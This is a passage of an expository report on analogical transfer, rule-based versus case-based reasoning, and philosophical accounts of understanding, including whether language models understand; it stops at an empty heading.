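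To get from the general to the doctor, you have to do three things. The first is noticing, which means that while thinking about the tumour, you have to remember the fortress and realise it may be relevant. You then map one situation onto the other by working out which parts correspond:

| The general | The doctor |
|---|---|
| The fortress is in the middle of the country | The tumour is inside the body |
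| The general wants to capture it with an army | The doctor wants to destroy it with rays |
| The whole army can't go down one road | Full-strength rays can't go along one path |
| One small group is too weak | One weak ray is too weak |
| Small groups set out on different roads | Weak rays start from different positions |
| They reach the fortress together | They reach the tumour together |

Finally, you apply the general's plan to the doctor's problem, which gives the last two lines of the right-hand column. You have to adjust the plan, because a ray can't be told to split up the way soldiers can. The doctor probably needs several machines.

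The two cases don't match perfectly, because the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas the rays would destroy healthy tissue and not themselves. They match only if you ignore the reason a full-strength attack is impossible. But ignoring too many details makes the comparison too general to be useful. One student, who had read a version in which the general learns of a single unmined road, concluded only that the general had some new information and that the doctor would need some too, which is true of both cases but doesn't suggest a treatment.

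Gick and Holyoak first told students that the story might help. All ten who read it found the converging-rays solution, three of them only after a reminder to use the story. None of the ten who read no story found it. In a larger written test, 76% of students found the solution with the story and 8% without it. Others in that test read about a general who splits up the army to put on an impressive parade, which is the same solution to a different problem, and only 49% of them solved the doctor's problem. A story helped more when the reason for the solution also matched, so students weren't just copying the solution.

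### Which parts of a story carry over

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, describes what people carry over when they draw an analogy. They leave out features of a single thing, so comparing the tumour to the fortress doesn't suggest that the tumour is made of stone. They keep relations between things, such as the roads leading to the fortress, and prefer those that belong to a connected system, especially one linked by causes. Gentner called this preference systematicity.

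In the general's story, the important relations form a connected system. A large force on one road sets off the mines, so the general needs small groups, and these are too weak unless they arrive together. The general also gives orders to soldiers, as the doctor does to nurses, but the theory gives this shared relation little weight because nothing in the plan depends on it.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, instead count a feature as structural if it affects whether the plan succeeds, whatever form the statement about it takes. If the doctor had only one ray machine, the plan would fail, so they would count this fact as structural. Their definition has the advantage of being tied to the goal, but you may not know which features are structural until you know how to solve the problem.

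### Having the answer and not using it

In the experiments described so far, all the students knew the story was supposed to help. In their fourth experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students memorise three stories, with the general's in the middle, as though the study were about memory, and then gave them the doctor's problem. They told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved it. Only 3 of the 15 students who got no hint solved it, and probably only one of those had used the story. Twelve of the 15 said they had not thought of using the stories.

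The students without the hint remembered the story. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 statements, and these students recalled 33.5 of them on average, slightly more than those who got the hint. They could have used the story's solution, but they did not connect it with the patient. Students did better in a fifth experiment that used just the one story, with 43% solving the problem before any hint and 76% by the end. It made no difference whether they tried the problem before reading the story or only afterwards.

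Across such studies, about 10% of people find the converging-rays solution unaided, about 30% find it after reading the story, and about 75% find it after a hint to use the story. Holyoak and Koh, who give these round figures, note that about 10% would probably have solved the problem without the story, so perhaps one person in five notices the connection without a hint. Even this may be an overestimate, because students who are given a story and then a puzzle can guess that the experimenter chose that order for a reason.

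Holyoak and Koh therefore looked for a case in which nobody would suspect a link. In the first of the 1980 experiments, one student had said the answer came from an advertisement about repairing expensive light bulbs with lasers from several angles. Holyoak and Koh turned this into a problem about a broken filament inside a sealed bulb. A strong laser would mend the filament but break the glass, and a weak one would do neither. Of the 21 students who had read about Duncker's problem in their psychology textbook three to seven days earlier, 81% thought of converging lasers, compared with 10% of the students whose textbook did not mention it.

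A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, and Holyoak and Koh think this is why so many students made the connection. They propose that each feature of a new problem helps bring to mind earlier situations that share it, and that people recall a situation when enough features match. An army and a ray share few obvious features. Holyoak and Koh found that surface and structural similarities both affect whether people think of an earlier case, but that structural similarities matter more once someone has told them to use that case.

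Reading a second story with a similar solution helps people notice that the first applies to a new problem. In experiments that Gick and Holyoak published in 1983, some students read the story about the general and one about firefighters who put out a large blaze by spraying it from many sides, then wrote down how the two were alike. Others read one such story and an unrelated one. Students with two matching stories were more likely to solve the doctor's problem, both before and after a hint. Both groups had read two stories and had equal reason to suspect that the stories mattered, so suspicion can't explain the difference.

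Gick and Holyoak's explanation is that comparing two examples leads people to form a schema, a general description of what the examples share. Here the schema would be something like "when a single strong force would do damage on the way, send many weak ones from different sides". With it, a person can recognise a new case without thinking back to the general or the firefighters. The schema is a principle in the sense this report uses, and the person got it by comparing two remembered cases.

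### Analogies in the laboratory

Students who meet a puzzle for the first time may not be typical of people who work on problems for years. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States and recorded their meetings. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two drew on anything outside biology. Typically, a researcher with a puzzling result would compare it with a similar experiment, or reason that a gene probably does what a similar gene does in another organism.

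These analogies are more like the light bulb story than the fortress story, and they suggest that experts retrieve useful cases easily because they know so many from the same field. They also suggest that the famous long-distance analogies in the history of science, such as the atom as a small solar system, are unusual. We can't tell from Dunbar's study how often long-distance analogies start a discovery, because it covered only four laboratories over a year, and meetings are only part of scientific work.

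Dunbar also found that the biologists tended to forget their analogies. They later remembered their conclusions but often not the comparisons that led to them. A scientist's account of a discovery may therefore make the work sound more like a derivation from principles than it was.

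## How far people reason from rules and principles

People can forget how they reached a conclusion, as Dunbar's biologists did, so asking them whether they used a rule is unreliable. Psychologists who think people reason from abstract rules have had to look for other evidence.

### Telling a rule from a remembered case

Suppose you see a large, brown, furry animal, hear it bark, and conclude that it is a dog. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish two ways to reach this conclusion. You may apply a rule that anything furry that barks is a dog. The animal either meets this condition or doesn't, and its size and colour make no difference. Or you may remember a similar dog, in which case size and colour matter and the match can be closer or looser. The same knowledge can be used either way. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to the next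 monkey, or guess that gorillas like bananas too because gorillas are like monkeys.

Both ways often give the same answer. Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992), in *The case for rules in reasoning*, therefore proposed eight signs that a person is using a rule:

- The person does as well on unfamiliar material as on familiar material.
- The person does as well on abstract material as on concrete material.
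- While still learning the rule, the person applies it to exceptions, as when a child says "goed".
- The person does worse on problems that need more rules.
- The person does better on a problem just after solving another that needs the same rule.
- The person mentions the rule, or part of it, when thinking aloud.
- Training on an abstract version of the rule helps the person with particular problems.
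- Training on problems from another subject helps as much as training on problems from the same subject.

By these standards, there is good evidence that people use modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". People told that if something is a gork then it is a flum, and that this thing is a gork, will conclude that it is a flum. They have never come across a gork, so they can't be relying on memories of one. Smith and colleagues argue that people also use rules about contracts, rules about causes, and the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Their list does not include modus tollens, the step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P", which is just as valid but much harder for people.

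Hahn and Chater think that several of the signs prove less than they seem to. People may solve a permission problem faster after solving another one, but they could be storing each problem in an abstract form and comparing the new one with it. How many rules a problem needs depends on which rules the theorist assumes. People who think aloud sometimes report rules that they did not follow. Doing better on familiar material doesn't show that people lack a rule, because they can have both a rule and remembered examples. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, describe people shifting with practice from computing an answer to retrieving a remembered example, much as Logan proposed. Kovacs and Ashby (2022), in *On what it means to automatize a rule*, had people sort images by a rule over about 633,000 trials. People came to link similar-looking images directly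 to a response, and the rule itself did not become automatic.

Hahn and Chater are more impressed by experiments in which people go beyond the cases they have seen. People who have learned to press a button longer for larger shapes will press longer than they ever have when they see a shape larger than any before. Someone who copied the response to the most similar earlier shape would not do this. But a very simple neural network can learn to do it too. Hahn and Chater classify the ordinary neural networks of the 1990s as using neither rules nor similar cases, because training leaves them with weights and no stored rules or cases to match against. If that is right, showing that someone does not rely on stored cases doesn't show that they use a rule.

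### Rules that people can learn in an hour

In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett describes asking scores of people why a woman named Catherine is often disappointed when she returns to a restaurant where she had an excellent meal. First-year students almost always proposed a cause, such as a change of chef, while people with a PhD in science nearly always gave a statistical reason. The statistical reason is that more restaurants serve an excellent meal some of the time than every time, so Catherine's first meal probably came from a restaurant that is only very good on average.

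People who get a PhD may have been better at such problems to begin with. Nisbett and his colleagues also taught students the law of large numbers in sessions of less than an hour, some with coloured balls in urns and others with everyday problems, such as choosing a college. Both methods made students more likely to give statistical answers to new problems, and combining them worked better still. In another study, the researchers taught students to ignore money they had already spent and could not recover. Two weeks later they rang the students, pretending to run an opinion poll, and asked questions that looked nothing like those in the training. The students still used the rule more than untrained people did, although the call gave no hint that it applied. Most of the students who read Gick and Holyoak's stories failed to use them without a hint.

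Teaching logic was much less successful. Neither an undergraduate course in formal logic nor two years of graduate study in philosophy improved students' reasoning about everyday problems involving "if" statements. Nisbett's explanation is that people already have rough versions of the statistical rules, which a teacher can improve, whereas some rules of logic are too artificial to build on. The subject someone studies also matters. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that students of psychology and medicine improved at statistical reasoning, while Nisbett reports that training in chemistry and law did not help.

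### Learning to "dax fep"

Everyday problems always leave some room for remembered examples. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, tried to remove them by inventing a small language in which people answer with rows of coloured circles. Four of its words name colours, so that "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The other three are operations:

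- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" swaps the whole of "wif blicket dax" with "lug", which gives blue, green, red, green.

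Lake and colleagues asked 30 people to follow instructions without telling them what the words meant. Participants saw two examples of each operation, which stayed on the screen so that memory would not limit them, and then answered new instructions by arranging circles. The 25 who passed the attention checks got 84.3% of the new instructions right, with every circle in place. Their accuracy was 76.0% on instructions that combined operations and 72.5% on the longest ones, which were longer than any they had studied. Overall accuracy for all 30 participants was 72.0%.

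The participants did well on unfamiliar material here, as people using rules should, but they were also recombining what they already knew. Adults already know how to repeat, alternate and reverse things, so the participants had to work out which of these operations went with which new word and then combine them. Their mistakes also suggest that they came with expectations. In 24.4% of the wrong answers, people had treated every word as standing for one circle, and when they got "kiki" wrong they often left the colours in their original order.

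The researchers gave the same task to recurrent neural networks, a common design before today's language models. They trained on the 14 study examples about 700 times over and never got more than 2.5% of the new instructions right. This was a weakness of those networks and their training, and later networks did better. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) describes a network that beat people on one part of the task later that year. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes another network, which Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 on many tasks of this kind to generalise as people do.

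### Reasoning without the brain's language areas

Some philosophers have held that people reason in the sentences of their own language. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two patients who had severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both scored at or near chance on tests of grammar and had trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

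In one test, two patients with brain damage saw a list of numbers and what it turned into, and had to work out the rule. For instance, 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7 because the rule is to write the list backwards and then forwards without repeating the number in the middle. By the same rule, 8, 6, 3 becomes 3, 6, 8, 6, 3. One patient found 19 of 25 rules and the other found 39 of 40, in line with people without brain damage. On a standard test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

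Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults. In the brain's language areas, the difference in response between sentences and lists of nonsense words was over four times as large as the difference between finding a rule and applying one. These areas responded no more strongly to syllogisms that need modus tollens than to easier ones that need modus ponens. Finding rules engaged a network that is active in many demanding tasks, while deduction engaged other areas.

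Two patients is a small sample, but people with aphasia this severe are rare, and two clear cases are enough to show that an adult can do this kind of reasoning with very little language. Both patients learned to reason before they lost their language, so the results don't show whether children need language to learn to reason. The results also don't settle whether people reason by following rules. Kean and colleagues list several explanations that fit, including that people simulate the situation in their heads, fill in templates from past experience, or apply rules to symbols.

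### What infants start with and what children build

Leibniz thought that some principles are in the mind from the beginning. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has spent decades searching for them in babies, who tend to look longer at what they don't expect. In a 1983 study, she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was behind a block, with both ends moving together. When the babies lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the pieces, as if they had taken the rod to be one thing.

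Spelke concludes from many such experiments that people have a few innate systems of "core knowledge", which cover objects, agents, number and the geometry of space. The system for objects includes general principles, such as that an object moves as a whole and can't pass through another. Critics reply that a baby may look longer at something for simpler reasons, such as how new or busy it looks. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues tried a version of the rod experiment with newborns, who looked longer at the whole rod. Babies therefore seem to develop this ability in their first few months, through experience or brain growth.

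In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Susan Carey argues that children also build concepts they did not have before, and her main example is number. On her account, babies can keep track of up to about three objects exactly and can tell roughly which of two larger groups has more. Neither ability gives them the idea of exactly seven. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four", but if you ask for three toys, they grab a handful. They learn what "one" means, then months later what "two" means, and then "three". At about three and a half, most realise how counting works and can then give you any number they can count to.

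Carey thinks that children first learn the number words as a list with little meaning, then notice an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a child who can think of "one more" already has the concept that the child is supposed to be acquiring. Lance Rips and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the first few number words don't tell a child whether the list goes on for ever or starts again at some point. The insight may also be narrower than Carey suggests. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found that many children who could count out any number they were asked for could not say how many things were in a box after someone added one more, so these children had learned a working procedure before the principle behind it.

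### Four cards

The case against the idea that people reason from rules begins with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

You need the E, because an odd number on its back would break the rule, and the 7, because a vowel on its back would break it. You don't need the 4, because either a vowel or a consonant on its back would fit the rule. In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason combined results from 128 people, and only 5 had chosen exactly the E and the 7. The most common answer, from 59 people, was the E and the 4, and 42 people chose the E alone. Nearly everyone chose the E, which takes modus ponens, but very few chose the 7, which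 takes modus tollens.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida, where the drinking age was then 19, a version of the Wason selection task about policing a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards described a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved the version with letters and numbers. This is the best-known example of a content effect, a change in how well people reason when the subject matter changes but the logic stays the same.

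One explanation is that the students remembered under-age drinkers and did not need a rule. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tested this in 1985 with a rule that nobody could have memories of: if one is to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 61% of people solved this version, compared with 19% for a version with cards. Cheng and Holyoak proposed that people have "pragmatic reasoning schemas", which Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes as sets of rules tied to a kind of situation, such as needing to meet a requirement before doing something. These schemas are more general than any memory of a bar but less general than logic.

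Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) argue for a narrower explanation, that people evolved a specialised ability to catch cheats. They found that people do much better when breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. But people also do well on rules about danger, such as wearing rubber gloves to clear up blood, where nobody is cheating.

Fodor and others have argued that checking the bar and checking the cards are different logical tasks, because a person checking the bar takes the drinking rule for granted and looks for people who break it, while a person checking the cards has to find out whether the rule is true. If they are right, the difference in content explains only part of the gap between 29 and 0.

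### Conclusions that people already believe

The same confusion does not arise with syllogisms, where the instructions are always to say whether a conclusion follows. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave people arguments such as this one:

No addictive things are inexpensive.

Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive, and they would still hold if cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world. The researchers varied whether the conclusion followed and whether people would believe it anyway. Averaged over their three experiments, people accepted the conclusion this often:

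| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| It follows | 89% | 56% |
| It does not follow | 71% | 10% |

Belief affected people's judgments more than logic did. On average, they accepted believable conclusions 80% of the time and unbelievable ones 33% of the time, a gap of 47 points. They also accepted conclusions that followed logically about 32 points more often than ones that didn't, which is hard to explain if people consult only their beliefs.

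### Knowing the rule and getting it wrong

Almost every adult knows that a number is even if its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. In 2013 the psychologist Gary Lupyan reported that some educated adults nevertheless call 798 odd, presumably because of the 7 and the 9. They made this mistake even with no time limit, and even when they could state the rule in full. A sizeable minority thought that 400 is "more even" than 798. Some people also refused to call a lopsided three-sided figure a triangle. Lupyan concluded that people only approximate rules and never fully ignore the details of the case in front of them.

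In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied people's knowledge of how everyday things work. In their first experiment, 16 graduate students at Yale rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 devices and other everyday things, such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of these work and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and fell again when the students had to answer a question that depended on the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found much less overconfidence, or none, when people rated their knowledge of film plots or of how to do things like bake biscuits. One reason they gave is that people can see many of a device's parts when they look at it, and easily mistake this for being able to explain it from memory.

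These students had time and paper, and nobody was trying to trick them. The simplest explanation for why they couldn't explain a lock is that they didn't know how locks work. It is harder to explain why people called 798 odd, because they clearly knew the rule.

### Having a rule and failing to apply it

The usual defence of human reasoning relies on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do with it on a particular occasion. Few people can follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they hear it, but with a pencil they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. They knew the grammar but ran out of memory while listening. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments on reasoning should be interpreted the same way. On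 this view, people who choose the wrong cards have sound principles, but something has kept them from applying those principles.

Evidence supports the defence in some cases. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's card task and found that 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six who discussed it. If 9% of people can solve it alone, only about four groups in ten should include anyone who can, so the other successful groups must have reached the answer through discussion. In every successful group, people who had started with the wrong answer came to accept the right one, which they could hardly have done without being able to recognise a good argument. On syllogisms, Thompson et al. (2018) note that telling people to reason logically makes them more accurate only if they have a high cognitive capacity. The defence predicts this for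 people whose obstacle was working memory, but the result gives no reason to credit the rest with a rule that they don't use even when told to.

Lapses of attention should also be fairly random. A tired person who knows the rule might misclassify 798 today and get it right tomorrow. But Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) report in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people who get an everyday reasoning question wrong tend to get it wrong again. Calling 400 "more even" than 798 doesn't look like a lapse either, since people give that opinion when they have time to think.

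The defence becomes unfalsifiable if every right answer is credited to the rule and every wrong one to interference. Hahn and Chater warn that this mistake is especially easy to make in psychology, because anything a person does depends on many mental processes at once and a theorist can always blame one of the others. To avoid it, a defender has to say in advance which rule people have and what stops them from using it, and then remove that obstacle. If people miss the 7 because they can't keep all the possibilities in mind, writing the possibilities down should help. If it doesn't, the defender should give up that explanation rather than look for another obstacle. Cheng and Holyoak's experiment shows why it also matters which rule the defender names. People who solve the problem about action A but fail the one about vowels may be correctly applying a rule about permission, and may never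 have had the logician's rule.

The same defence can be made for machines. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared the written reasoning of 18 models with 54 transcripts of people thinking aloud, and found more abstraction in the people's. They also argue that the models have useful reasoning abilities that they don't use unprompted, because suggesting a suitable way to organise the work improved results on complex problems by up to 66.7%. But the suggestion might have done part of the reasoning for the model, rather than bringing out an ability it already had. The same doubt applies to the students who solved the card task in groups, since some may have learned the rule from the discussion.

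## What it is to understand something

Some adults in Lupyan's study could state the rule for even numbers but still called 798 odd. Whether they understood what an even number is depends on what understanding requires. Vafa said that AI researchers have no consensus on this. Philosophers don't either, but they have developed several definite answers, nearly all with people in mind.

### Sentences, reasons and subjects

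An English speaker understands the sentence "The house burned down because of faulty wiring" whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls this linguistic understanding and distinguishes it from the kinds that epistemologists study. Whether a system trained mostly on text can have even linguistic understanding is a separate dispute about how words get their meanings.

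Understanding why something is so takes more than learning its cause. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. This person understands the sentence, believes it and apparently knows why there are tides. But Pritchard expects them to keep asking questions, because they have no idea how the Moon's pull could move the sea in that way.

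People also understand whole subjects, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War. This involves many facts and how they relate, whereas understanding why something is so can require much less. You may understand why your tumble-dryer isn't working, because you can see it is unplugged, but understand almost nothing about tumble-dryers.

You can know that it is raining by opening your eyes, without knowing what makes it rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), some scholars therefore think that "understanding" is a better translation than "knowledge" for the Greek word *episteme*, which Aristotle used for what we gain by demonstrating a fact from its cause. His standard is much higher than the everyday one. We say that someone understands why a coffee cup spilled without expecting them to deduce it from first principles. A critic who denies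 that a language model understands because it can't derive its answers from first principles is applying Aristotle's standard.

Feeling that you understand something is different from understanding it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can leave people just as satisfied as a good one. Henk de Regt replied that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Rozenblit and Keil's work supports his claim that it isn't sufficient, since their students felt they understood locks until they had to explain one.

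### Seeing what depends on what

According to Jonathan Kvanvig, to understand a subject is to grasp "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information about it. A person could know the date and winner of every battle in a war without seeing that one defeat made the next unavoidable. On Kvanvig's account, this person knows a lot about the war but doesn't understand it. Understanding also requires the information to be at least mostly true.

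Stephen Grimm agrees about connections but thinks we grasp relations in the world, not just relations among our beliefs. He compares this grasp to a map of what depends on what, on which you can change one thing and follow the effects. For example, rain wets both the streets and the roofs. Someone who has only noticed that wet streets go with wet roofs might expect the roofs to be wet after a cleaner hoses down the street. Someone with the map knows that hosing the street doesn't wet the roofs. Both give the same answer on rainy days, so you have to ask about the hose to tell them apart.

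### Explaining, inferring and foreseeing

Alison Hills describes understanding as a kind of control over reasons. A person could accept on a friend's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. On Hills's account, the person understands only if they can, among other things, follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in a similar case, such as deciding whether this reason also supports a gift to a wealthy college.

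In De Regt's view, a scientist who understands a theory can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, if you think of the air in a sealed tin as many small particles in motion, you can see that heating it will make them move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. Someone who calculates the pressure from the temperature with an equation gets a more precise answer, but may have had no idea beforehand whether it would go up or down. De Regt's condition is looser than Hills's in one way, because a scientist can meet it without being good at explaining things.

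Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object to treating such abilities as what distinguishes understanding. They argue that even simple knowledge requires an ability to follow what happens in the world. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, you must be able to notice when it changes. They accept that people who understand can do these things, but deny that the abilities are special. If they are right, we don't need to look for a special ability in people or machines before crediting them with understanding.

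### A small store that yields a large one

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) compares a logic student with their teacher. Right after cramming for an exam, the student might be able to recite more facts about logic than the teacher, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher has never memorised. But the teacher can rebuild the proof from a few basic facts and rules of thumb. Wilkenfeld claims that to understand something is to be in the teacher's position, and that one person understands it better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

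The same idea works for lists. Few people can recite the first 50 Fibonacci numbers, but anyone who knows that the list begins with 1 and 1, and that each later number is the sum of the two before it, can write out all 50. The rule is much shorter than the list, and on this account the ratio of their lengths matters.

Wilkenfeld considers several objections. A six-year-old whose father is late because a meeting ran long seems to understand why he is late, without having compressed anything. Wilkenfeld replies that the account only compares people, and that the child's mother, who has sat through such meetings and could say much more about them, understands better. The account might also seem to imply that people with excellent memories understand less, since they have no need to compress. But a person can store the same thing in both full and compact form. Wilkenfeld remembers the multiplication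 table up to 12 and also knows that multiplying is repeated adding. So a large memory doesn't count against understanding if the person also stores something more compact.

A harder case is a scatter of 22 measurements that roughly follow a simple curve. You could remember the simple curve and the error at each point, or a far more complicated curve that passes close to all of them. The complicated curve may take less memory to store, but it follows measurement errors and would predict new points badly. Wilkenfeld accepts that if you care only about these 22 points, the complicated curve gives you more understanding. But it seems more natural to say that someone who can only reproduce the old data has understood nothing, and that compression is worth having because it usually helps with new cases.

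Wilkenfeld also limits the account to people. A pattern in the symbols might help a computer store a proof but not help a person rebuild it, and Wilkenfeld accepts that only the kind of compression people can use counts as understanding. Applying the account to a language model therefore extends it.

### Concepts, facts and principles in a language model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make that extension in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Like Kvanvig and Grimm, they take understanding to consist in grasping connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding that a language model could have, based on what the model connects.

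Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. A model that has it responds to "the colored bridge in SF", the name "Golden Gate Bridge" and a photograph of the bridge with the same internal pattern of activity. State-of-the-world understanding connects such patterns to each other, which amounts to knowing facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can also involve tracking changes, such as the positions of pieces during a board game. Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule or procedure that produces them all. Remembering that 36 + 59 is 95 is knowing a fact, while knowing the carrying rule is principled understanding.

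Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a small network trained only on addition that starts again at a fixed number, as a clock does, so that 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network first stored its training examples and later developed a procedure that also worked on sums outside them. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this procedure meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for understanding. It relies on facts of geometry, brings many answers under one principle, takes up less room than the list it replaced, as Wilkenfeld requires, and extends to new cases, as Hills requires. But the network could only output sums, not state its procedure, so if Hills is right that understanding also requires being able to explain, the network did not understand.

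Training fixed the network's procedure, and the network could not later adapt it to a different kind of problem. Beckmann and Queloz call this a crystallized grasp of principles. A fluid grasp would mean finding a new principle on the spot, for instance by working out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They borrow the terms from psychologists, who distinguish practised skill from the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They wrote in 2025 that the language models of the time usually had more trouble with such puzzles than people did.

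The distinction helps in assessing the claim by Kambhampati, Mitchell and other critics that language models combine templates, rules of thumb or stored procedures. Beckmann and Queloz reply that this may be a good criticism of a model's fluid grasp of a subject, but the model could still have a crystallized grasp, since a stored procedure can embody the subject's structure. The two kinds are hard to separate, at least in people. Lake's participants learned the invented words within minutes, which looks fluid, but they relied on operations they already knew.

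Beckmann and Queloz also describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side, including general procedures, memorised text and crude shortcuts. They think this makes a model less trustworthy than a person, because people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a great deal, and they quote Einstein on the aim of science to support this. That is a fair description of physics, but it doesn't fit as well with the people who let their beliefs sway their judgment of syllogisms. If a mixture of good and bad mechanisms makes it hard to say that a model understands, it should also make it hard to say that those people do.

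### Could you rebuild it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, proposed a test of understanding that people can try on themselves. *Truly Part Of You* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from the computer scientist Drew McDermott's complaint about AI programs of the 1970s. A programmer would store a statement such as "happiness is a state of mind" and suppose that the program now had some grasp of happiness. McDermott suggested replacing the English names with arbitrary codes and seeing whether the program still looked impressive. Without the names, nobody could tell whether the statement was about happiness or hamburgers.

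In Yudkowsky's version of the test, you ask whether you could regenerate a piece of knowledge if someone deleted it from your mind. Many people believe that light is waves because a physicist said so. If they forgot it, they could only ask a physicist again. Likewise, if a program stores "seven plus six is thirteen" as a bare record and loses it, someone has to type it in again.

The test gets stricter as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky expected that he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he forgot every proof of it. Someone who had also forgotten the theorem would first have to notice that there was something to prove, perhaps after being told that the longest side of a right triangle can be calculated when the other two sides are 3 and 4. Someone who had forgotten even the idea of proof would have to reinvent it, and it took people a long time to invent.

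Yudkowsky cares about this for a practical reason. A shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who follows the procedure without understanding it won't know what to do after accidentally dropping in an extra pebble. So the test measures much the same thing as Grimm's map, since someone who could rebuild the procedure could also repair it.

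Failing the test is informative only where there is a principle to rebuild from. One reader of *Truly Part Of You* pointed out that nobody can derive the Spanish word for "desk", yet someone who uses the word correctly surely understands it. Another, in the discussion of *Seq Rerun Truly Part Of You*, pointed out that nobody can derive a stranger's given name, although people can work out that a heavier object has more energy of motion than a lighter one at the same speed. The result also depends on what the person still remembers. Someone who forgot that light is waves but remembered that waves interfere with one another, and that light does too, could work out the forgotten belief.

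Another reader had memorized as little as possible and worked out the rest when needed. Little of what this reader stored is redundant, so deleting a few pieces at random would do permanent damage. Yudkowsky's test therefore conflicts with Wilkenfeld's account. The person with the most compact store can regenerate deleted details but not a deleted core, while someone with a more wasteful memory may have enough overlapping facts to recover the core. To do well on both, a person needs a compact core and many connections around it.

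### A bag of map-pieces

*Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don't Really Understand Things”*, a November 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses what language models might lack. It describes photographing small parts of a world map, putting the photographs in a bag and forgetting the original. A person would try to assemble them into one map. The post suggests that a language model keeps them in the bag and can join three or four to answer a question, but would never look at the whole and guess that the continents had moved, or notice that some pieces can't fit together.

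As evidence, the writer reports having often seen models define a symbol in one part of a proof and later use it as if it meant something else. A person who begins with a picture of why the theorem is true, and writes each step to match it, would be less likely to do this. On this view, the models lack a single picture from which the parts come. This is close to Kvanvig's requirement that information hang together, but this one applies to everything a thinker believes, not just to one subject.

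The writer says that the impression came first and the explanation afterwards. Several readers replied that people don't assemble their maps either. One had played a strategy game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of their rules about food and industry contradicted each other. The writer grants that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces, but tentatively answers that people can notice and repair an inconsistency without needing a bigger brain. The complaint about symbols soon became outdated. The proof of the unit distance result that OpenAI announced six months later could not have passed the mathematicians' checks if its symbols had changed meaning halfway through.

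### Four people add up a row of numbers

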